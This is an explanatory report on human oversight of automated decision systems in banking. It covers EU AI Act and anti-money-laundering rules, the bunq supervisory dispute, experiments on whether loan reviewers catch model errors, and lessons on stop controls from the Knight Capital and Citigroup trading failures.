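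There are good reasons for leaving fraud detection off the high-risk list. Fraud filters protect customers from theft, and delays in improving them could expose customers to new scams. Detailed explanations of why the software stopped a payment could also help criminals avoid the next block.

But these reasons do not justify exempting banks from every oversight duty. Even the credit-scoring duties seem to allow a human on the loop, so a filter could still act within seconds. Secrecy is a reason to limit what customers learn about the software, but not a reason to have too few trained analysts to release wrongly blocked payments. Lawmakers also did not always treat fraud detection as incompatible with the high-risk duties. As the law firm William Fry points out in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the category for life and health insurance has no fraud exception, so an insurer's pricing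 system stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud.

The case for some duty seems strongest when a block lasts a long time. A customer can often fix a declined card payment within minutes by confirming it on a phone. Losing access to a current account for three weeks can be worse than not getting a loan, because wages and rent go through the account.

### The human-intervention rule in the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

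A separate law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, fills part of the gap for money laundering. It applies to banks from 10 July 2027, almost five months before the AI Act's duties for credit scoring. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

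The rule requires human intervention in three kinds of decisions: whether to start, refuse or continue a business relationship, whether to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and whether to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. An occasional transaction is one outside a lasting relationship, so the rule does not clearly cover a single transfer by an existing customer.

| What the software does | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does Article 76 require human intervention? |
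|---|---|---|
| Flags a forged payslip in a loan application | No, because of the fraud exception | Not listed |
| Holds one payment by an existing customer | No | Not listed |
| Moves a customer to stricter laundering checks | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | Yes |
| Refuses or closes an account over laundering risk | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | Yes |
| Closes a laundering alert | No | Not listed |

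If the bank closed the camper van seller's account, a person would have to review the decision, and he could challenge it by sending the sale contract. If the bank only held the transfer, he might have to rely on data protection law. The exception for reports could also leave him with little to challenge. A bank must not tell a customer that it has reported him, so it may struggle to explain a closure that resulted from the report.

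Article 76 does not define "meaningful". The data protection authorities' test for Article 22 of the GDPR would be a natural starting point. How often someone must intervene is less clear. Read literally, the rule covers every decision to accept or refuse a customer. An online bank that opens 2,000 accounts a day would then need about 28 people to spend five minutes on each account. On a looser reading, people could examine refusals and unusual applications and check only a sample of the rest. This is more practical but hard to reconcile with the words "any decision".

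EBA staff seem comfortable with extensive automation. In May 2026 interviews for Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Alain Otaegui, an EBA policy expert, said banks may automate customer checks and fraud detection to a high degree, but he wanted them to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, cited false positives as one concern.

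Those remarks are not binding guidance, and a human on the loop is a weaker safeguard than Article 76 appears to require for opening and closing accounts. A bank that designs its customer checks to meet only the EBA staff's minimum may have to add people to those checks by July 2027.

### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The Dutch online bank bunq has fought its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), over both the automated and the human parts of screening. Bunq assigned each new private customer a "regular user profile", derived from customer data with the help of AI, instead of asking what the account was for. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. When a customer no longer fitted the profile,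 bunq asked questions and adjusted the profile if necessary.

DNB objected that bunq could not learn anything about the purpose of a particular account from an assumption about customers in general. It also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual payments if every customer started with the same profile. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its methods.

On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, largely rejected both objections. Dutch law required banks to establish the purpose of an account but did not prescribe how, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*. A reasoned assumption was enough if it let bunq assess the risk. But DNB noted in its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) that the judges had upheld its findings on the origin of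 customers' money, the identity of companies' ultimate owners and the checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers.

The ruling allowed automated screening under a Dutch law with open standards, but it did not decide how much human involvement such screening needs. Article 76 will add a requirement for human involvement in 2027.

The later dispute was mostly about how staff handled the alerts. On 6 May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failures between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), staff had closed most alerts in four high-risk customer files without giving a reason, or with a reason DNB could not follow. When they investigated an alert, they usually looked at the single payment and ignored the rest of the customer's behaviour.

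One of the four customers, a flower trader, had an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months, the company told bunq to expect about €1.5 million a month. An analyst called this a "very high amount but their connections with suppliers justify it", and a colleague agreed to clear the account. The company had named suppliers in Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but DNB found no payments to or from those countries. The software had raised many alerts and people had asked for documents, but nobody seems to have compared the answers with the payments.

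Another customer traded in cryptocurrency. His payments to and from one business partner produced 75 alerts on 68 transactions. In one series of 20 similar payments, bunq reported the first ten to the financial intelligence unit but not the last ten. An analyst had described one of the unreported payments as normal activity. DNB concluded that bunq's choice of what to report was arbitrary, and suspected that different analysts had judged similar payments differently.

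The software also had faults and missed some conspicuous payments. The four files are not evidence of how well bunq handled alerts in general, because DNB had deliberately looked for high-risk customers with unusual transactions. To choose the private customers, DNB used an isolation forest, a machine-learning method that splits the data at random and treats customers who quickly end up on their own as unusual. DNB's supervisors then made the final selection.

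bunq accepted that it might have accidentally missed some warning signs but disputed other findings. It completed a programme of repairs at the end of 2024, which DNB counted in its favour. DNB rejected its objection to the fine in October 2025, and bunq went to court the following month, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

Larger banks have had similar trouble. In July 2026, DNB fined ABN Amro for structural shortcomings in how it monitored some of its high-risk customers, according to NL Times' *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks* (2026).

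Fines like these give banks a reason to raise more alerts and drop customers who trigger many of them. In *Fight against money laundering must be more focused* (2022), DNB lists the unnecessary refusal or exclusion of customers among the side effects of banks' role as gatekeepers. The underlying study, *Van herstel naar balans*, found that banks were dropping substantial numbers of customers. To limit this harm, a bank could record how many blocked customers it later cleared and how long each waited, and report those figures to its board alongside the number of suspicious cases it found.

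## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a model's errors

A bank can seldom tell from its own records how well its reviewers judge, because the reviewer's decision is often the only evidence of the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by staging decisions whose results they can check. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran such an experiment with 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed advice from a discriminatory model as readily as from a fair one.

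### Overseeing a fair model and a discriminatory one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first needed applicants whose behaviour they knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. As borrowers, these people received play money worth €4.30, which an investment tripled, and chose how much to return to the lender. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes.

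The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

That summer, 705 banking professionals and 706 recruiters each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic model. The screen showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Lenders earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers sent back, so they had a reason to choose well.

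The warning did not change how often people took the advice. They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and people with a model earned no more than people without one.

But the advice still changed who got the money and the jobs. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With a fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With a generic model, participants discriminated against women instead of men, and still against Italians. A model's advice can evidently change the overall outcomes for whole groups even if most reviewers give it only limited weight. EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot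 prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The experiment's design limits what banks can learn from it in two ways. Participants saw the same facts about applicants as the models did, so they had nothing to add except their own opinions. They also had to look for a bias in the whole system rather than a mistake in one file. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and a veto will not remove discrimination, but weaker evidence on whether an officer with the right documents would notice that an applicant had repaid her car loan.

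In later interviews and workshops, thirteen participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions and the model's had turned out well. They thought people were better at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, and doubted that software could rate an interview. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first. If a bank's directors have not decided what counts as fair, they should not expect its credit officers to make up for that.

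### When lenders know more than the model

Professionals have done better where they knew something the model did not. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each. On 30 November 2018, the platform gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the limit to reflect their expertise and private information. The others saw only the recommendation.

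Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the control group's.

Nearly all of the improvement came from private firms without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media. The model probably already had most of the information outsiders could get about those firms, whereas a supplier who speaks to a small workshop every week hears things that nobody has published.

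The slider made payment results worse for customers that many suppliers were competing for. But total orders grew 68% more among lenders with the slider, so some may have accepted slow payers to win sales. A manager who looked only at late payments would count those overrides as mistakes.

The experiment was short, the loans carried no interest, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The borrowers were also businesses, so this kind of lending is outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

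*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied professional loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company fully automated its loan decisions in 2021 but brought officers back in mid-2023, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. An officer now reads the model's report, talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

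For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with what the company would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers added to profit. They added more when their notes recorded facts such as support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at peak hours or around public holidays.

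Each type of recorded fact was associated with only about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of extra profit on the amount lent. The signs of fatigue and distrust of the model were associated with losses of up to about 1.4 points. These are correlations. They cover only approved loans, so they do not measure how many good applicants the officers turned away.

*The Power of Disagreement* provides better evidence on wrongly refused borrowers. In this field experiment, human evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some could see the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said the gain came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm. They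 wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more bad loans. But decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared an algorithm with human underwriters who decided without it. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. Referring complicated files to loan officers therefore makes sense only if the officers can find information the model did not have.

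### How a score can change the lending standard

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) recruited 2,140 American laypeople online and asked some of them to decide on government loans for home improvements. The researchers measured how risky participants thought an applicant was and, separately, how willing they were to lend at a given level of risk.

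Seeing a risk score made participants' estimates more accurate. It also made them less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Hypothetically, participants who put an applicant's risk of default at 20% might approve 70 of 100 such loans without a score, but only 64 with one. In a parallel test on whether to detain defendants before trial, the score widened the racial disparity by 1.9%.

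Loan officers may behave differently, but Green and Chen cite research in which finance professionals were even more prone than laypeople to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If officers react in the same way, a committee could set the limit at a 10% risk of default while its officers in practice apply 8%.

### Overriding more often without judging better

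Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they respond. Langer and colleagues cite a study that applies it to the oversight of AI. It requires two figures. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides. Together they give a measure of judgement called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

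d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The credit officers in the worked example correct 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 4% of sound results. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, their d′ is −0.25 − (−1.75), or about 1.5. An officer who overrode right and wrong recommendations equally often would have a d′ of zero.

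Officers with a d′ of 1.5 can still choose how suspicious they must be before they override a recommendation. The table shows four such thresholds for 1,000 recommendations, of which 150 are wrong.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overrides | Errors corrected | Sound results overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 38 | 30 | 8 | +22 |
| 40% | 4% | 94 | 60 | 34 | +26 |
| 60% | 11% | 181 | 90 | 91 | −1 |
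| 80% | 26% | 338 | 120 | 218 | −98 |

Suppose a manager urges the officers to challenge the model more, and they move from the second row to the third. They now catch 60% of errors instead of 40%, but they have nearly doubled their overrides without judging any better, and the review no longer provides any benefit.

If the officers had better information instead, their d′ might rise to 2. They could then catch the same 60% of errors while still overturning only 4% of sound results, for a net gain of 56. They couldn't achieve this by adjusting their level of suspicion, because with a d′ of 1.5 the largest possible net gain would be about 27, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

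The same distinction helps explain the experiments. The JRC's participants followed the fair and generic models equally often, so their d′ for telling the two apart was close to zero. In Lu's experiment, evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but a larger share of their overrides were right, which is consistent with a higher d′.

A bank can calculate d′ only for files where it knows the right answer. The formula also assumes that officers' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations, so small differences in d′ mean little.

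### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that a law relying on human reviewers may do harm if they are often bad at catching errors. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, and finds that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. In his view, requiring oversight gives false reassurance, which lets an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person is formally in control. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

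A bank could fall into the same pattern. Suppose its validators find that a new credit model scores freelancers inaccurately. The credit committee could delay the launch for six months while developers repair the model, or launch on time on condition that an officer reads every freelancer's file. If the officers catch few of the errors, the condition will have done little except allow an earlier launch, and the refusals that freelancers complain about will carry an officer's name.

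Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that organisations adopt these systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, then rely on the same experts to supervise them.

Human involvement can also make customers trust a system more, whether or not it improves the system. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice from an AI system alone or from one whose output a banker could change. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially on riskier decisions. The advice was just as good with the banker, and customers benefited from following it. But their greater willingness to follow it did not come from a belief that the banker had improved it. They might have followed bad advice just as willingly, which is the danger Green describes.

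Green's argument applies most strongly to reviewers who have only the model's inputs, and less strongly to officers who interview applicants, as in the Chinese study, which appeared after his article. He defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces an output. That definition excludes sampling declined files and repairing a data feed, and he objects to neither. He also does not want algorithms to decide alone.

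### Conditions under which reviewers help

One of the best examples of successful review comes from outside finance. Chouldechova (2022) studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had given call workers some wrong risk scores. The workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. This was probably because they also had the caller's account and could see when a score did not fit it.

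Credit officers need similar knowledge from outside the model. HIIG, a German internet research institute, gives two examples: an applicant whose income has dropped because she is receiving parental benefits, and an applicant who owns property that could serve as security. A model might count the lower income against the first applicant and overlook the second applicant's property. An officer who can ask about these circumstances has a reason to disagree with the score.

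Asking questions takes time. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In China, officers contributed less at peak hours, which suggests that even half an hour for each applicant is not enough when officers' schedules are too full.

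Reviewers need more than an override button to have authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding must not damage a reviewer's career, as it can where managers measure how many cases each person closes. But changing the incentives can have side effects. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge officers on how their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Favouritism then did less harm and the officers' extra knowledge helped more, but tiredness and distrust of the model did more harm.

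Feedback is the hardest condition for a lender to meet, because borrowers may default long after the loan is approved, and the lender can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. Participants in the JRC's study complained of a lack of feedback, and without it, reviewers may not improve with experience.

Green proposes making organisations prove that they meet such conditions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Walter (2023) similarly concludes of the AI Act that organisations should rely on human supervisors only where they have shown that such supervision prevents harm.

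A commercial bank is unlikely to put its credit model to a public vote, but its board could demand the same evidence. For the freelancers, the bank might run a trial before launch in which officers review 300 old files, including some with known errors. If the officers caught few of the errors, the committee would have to fix the model or exclude freelancers from it.

Green would keep an algorithm out of human decision-making unless there is evidence that it improves the decisions and that the oversight works. A bank that lacks this evidence may go back to manual lending, which the car-loan experiment shows can be worse. Banks applying this rule should therefore also test their loan officers without the model and compare the results.

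Passing one trial before launch is not enough, because officers who do well in it may behave differently a year later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk tool and then drifted back towards their old habits.

### Testing the usual remedies

Banks usually try to improve review by giving officers explanations, but the evidence on whether this works is contradictory. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which explanations helped evaluators, particularly when the algorithm's stated reasons were inconsistent with one another. Evaluators did best when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. Gender bias also fell.

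By contrast, the JRC's participants saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted, but became no more critical of the discriminatory model. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

These results may be compatible. A general explanation of how an algorithm works does not show reviewers which of its recommendations are wrong. A list of reasons for one recommendation can, but only if reviewers have something to check it against. An officer who reads "Open car loan: minus 52 points" can spot the error if they also have the bank's letter confirming that the loan was repaid. Without the letter, the explanation may just make the wrong score look well founded.

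Training is popular, but it has not reliably helped reviewers catch errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the effects of training, and of showing reviewers how confident a system is, as inconsistent. In the experiment that The Parliament Magazine describes, several rounds of practice did not help. The AI Act calls for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but the JRC's participants followed the generic model even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This may help because it gives officers feedback they otherwise lack, but a bank should check that they can then find errors the course did not cover.

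Planting test errors in the normal queue is better established as a way to measure how well reviewers catch errors than as a way to improve their reviewing. The fault at the child-protection hotline was in effect an accidental test of this kind, and it showed how experienced staff behaved when they did not know anyone was checking. A bank could collect similar evidence deliberately, as long as its software stops the test files before they affect a real applicant.

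The bank should plant few errors, because planting many could backfire. If 15% of real recommendations are wrong and the test files raise the share to 30%, officers may reasonably become more suspicious. They would then catch more of the planted errors but also overturn more sound recommendations, like the officers in the third row of the table.

The last common remedy is to have officers decide before they see the score. Researchers often use this design, which lets them measure how far an AI system's advice changes people's minds, and in which direction. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, laypeople judged loan applications alone before an AI system advised them.

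Suppose an officer reviews 200 test files, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. Before she sees the model's score, she decides correctly on 70 of those 100 files and on 75 of the others. After she sees it, she is right on only 45 of the files the model got wrong, but on 92 of those it got right. In a normal queue, where 15% of recommendations are wrong, seeing the score would raise her accuracy from about 74% to 85%, but the model alone would also be right 85% of the time. Her review adds no accuracy overall because she gives up many of her correct objections once she sees the score.

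The bank knows this only because it recorded her first decision. It could have a colleague review the files where she first disagreed with the model and later changed her mind. But deciding twice takes longer, and an officer in a hurry may enter a careless first answer because she knows she will see the model's score.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a variation with online participants who predicted whether defendants would comply with the terms of their release. After each prediction, an assistant showed the algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's answer. In lending, this could stop a poor score from replacing a good judgement. But the assistant would probably not detect that a score was based on an outdated register entry.

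## Trading failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup, and the power to stop

The reviewers in those experiments could think before a decision took effect. Trading software can send thousands of orders while someone reads a single warning, so overseeing it depends on setting limits beforehand and being able to stop it quickly. Staff at Knight Capital, a US broker, took 45 minutes to stop a faulty system in 2012. At Citigroup, a mistaken order ran for almost 14 minutes in 2022.

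Both firms were using conventional trading programs, not AI systems on the AI Act's high-risk list. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, confirms that even AI-based trading is not on that list. The cases are still useful to banks with high-risk systems because regulators documented how people tried to intervene and what the delays cost.

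### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of it went through a router, a program that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the router still contained code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop at that point. Knight did not retest the old code after the change.

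In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

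Once trading began, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old code. The router sent millions of child orders in response to 212 small customer orders. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits, so the person watching had to know them, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the position was coming from.

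Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

Going back to the previous version is usually a sensible response to a bad update, and the bank in the worked example plans to do the same with its credit model. Going back failed at Knight because nobody had tested how the old version would handle the new orders.

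Knight lost more than $460 million and received a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly generated prices from leftover test data. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

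### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority explains why it fined the firm. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

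The trader checked the total, but in a field whose data feed was down. The program had replaced the missing price with −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every dismissible warning at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed a message that market data were missing instead of a figure. A final pop-up displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

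The FCA's figures, which are rounded, show what happened to the 349 stock orders in the basket.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that traders could not override blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
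| They could still trade until the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was supposed to spread the sales over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares.

Citigroup had staff assigned to catch such problems. The staff who normally monitored the firm's own orders were on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to colleagues who usually monitored clients' orders. These colleagues received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not escalate them. They were busy phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. A separate risk team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the orders were cancelled, and followed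 up four hours later.

The trader noticed the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a related trade correctly. The risk screen showed a rapidly growing $800 million bet against European shares, but the trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion in the opposite direction. The trader tried several times to cancel the basket and succeeded at 9:10:30.

The trades cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA fined the London firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. BaFin, the German supervisor, fined the bank's German firm a further €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024), a penalty the news site Zawya links to the same mistake. The three fines totaled about $92 million, almost twice the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss.

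### Hard limits and warnings that people can dismiss

Regulators use "hard block" for a limit that a trader cannot override and "soft block" for one that a trader can dismiss. The PRA notes that only 65 of the 711 warnings came from hard blocks, but these blocks stopped $248 billion of orders whether or not the trader read the warnings. The other 646 warnings had no effect once the trader dismissed them.

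The trader's mistake also reflected a weakness that Citigroup could have found earlier. In November 2020, another trader in the same business had closed a similar pop-up and explained that such messages often appeared because of problems with market data. People who see many harmless warnings learn to dismiss them, just as an analyst may become careless when 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. An internal audit in August 2020 had also found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

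Hard blocks also fail if their limits are badly set. Citigroup's limit for a single stock was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

According to the FCA, a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, but its London desk did not. Knight also had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for its router. A bank reviewing a system should therefore check which controls its other departments already use.

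A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check, and at the same time a software bug disabled a control against duplicate orders. In May of that year, a client's order set off about 600 child orders a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the system had sent 1,066,493. Sending that many at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the alert depended on the disabled control. A separate count of outgoing orders would have avoided that dependence.

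A hard block that stops a legitimate order can leave a bank exposed while prices move against it, so soft blocks are still useful for orders that are unusual but possibly correct. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup's system had made the trader retype the basket's value in dollars, it could have compared the intended $58 million with the $444 billion actually entered.

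### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets detailed rules for banks and other firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept these rules after it left the EU, so they applied when Citigroup's trader made the mistake.

Before launching or substantially updating an algorithm that executes orders, a firm must test the algorithm separately from live trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. The firm must also limit in advance the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and how many instruments and trading venues the algorithm can use. It must record who made each material change, who approved it and when. A review before approval would have given Knight a second chance to find the mistake, but only if the reviewer checked all eight servers as well as the code.

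During trading, automatic controls must block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes and limit the number of messages the firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may override a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the request and a designated person has authorised it.

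ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent order and to the running total of child orders, because a runaway program can send a million orders that each look normal. Comparing the orders entering Knight's router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of an event. But people may still respond slowly. Citigroup's system produced its 284 alerts in about six seconds, yet the sales continued for almost 14 minutes.

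Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately at every trading venue. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. The regulation therefore also requires a plan for managing any remaining positions and a way to shut down without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year.

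EU supervisors reviewed firms' order limits in 2024. ESMA reports that most firms had built these limits into their trading and risk management, but that practices often differed and were not always robust.

### What makes a stop usable

From December 2027, the AI Act will require that people be able to bring a credit-scoring system to a stop in a safe state. Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected the router at any time, so the technical means to stop a system are not enough.

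Staff first need a trigger, a condition for stopping the system before they know what is wrong with it. Knight's senior staff saw the position growing, but the firm tried to diagnose the problem first. A rule to disconnect the router whenever that account exceeded its limit would have required no diagnosis. The suspension criteria for the credit model in the worked example serve the same purpose.

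A trigger should allow for some false alarms. Suppose a five-minute pause costs a broker $200,000 in lost business, while a real fault costs $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 0.4%. Staff who wait until they are sure will usually act too late, and they will wait if they expect to be blamed for an unnecessary pause.

Someone on duty must also have the authority to act on the trigger. During the runaway order of May 2021, Citigroup's IT support team asked a trading desk for approval before cancelling anything. ESMA does not consider IT departments to have the power to challenge traders independently, so a bank that relies on technicians to stop trading needs to give them that power explicitly. The bank also has to name a deputy to cover holidays, who should practise the task beforehand. If the bank uses an outside supplier's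 trading algorithm, ESMA wants the contract to let the bank suspend it without the supplier's consent. A lender should ask for the same right when it buys a credit model.

The person who stops the system then needs a working fallback. Knight's old code and the Citigroup trader's repeated attempts to cancel are good reasons to rehearse both the stop and the return to an earlier version. A rehearsal should use current data and follow a case through every connected system. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, which could not show how a mistaken order would pass between them.

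### When an automatic limit must act first

Even a well-prepared person needs time. If a fault causes harm at a rate r, the total harm before the system stops is roughly

harm = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

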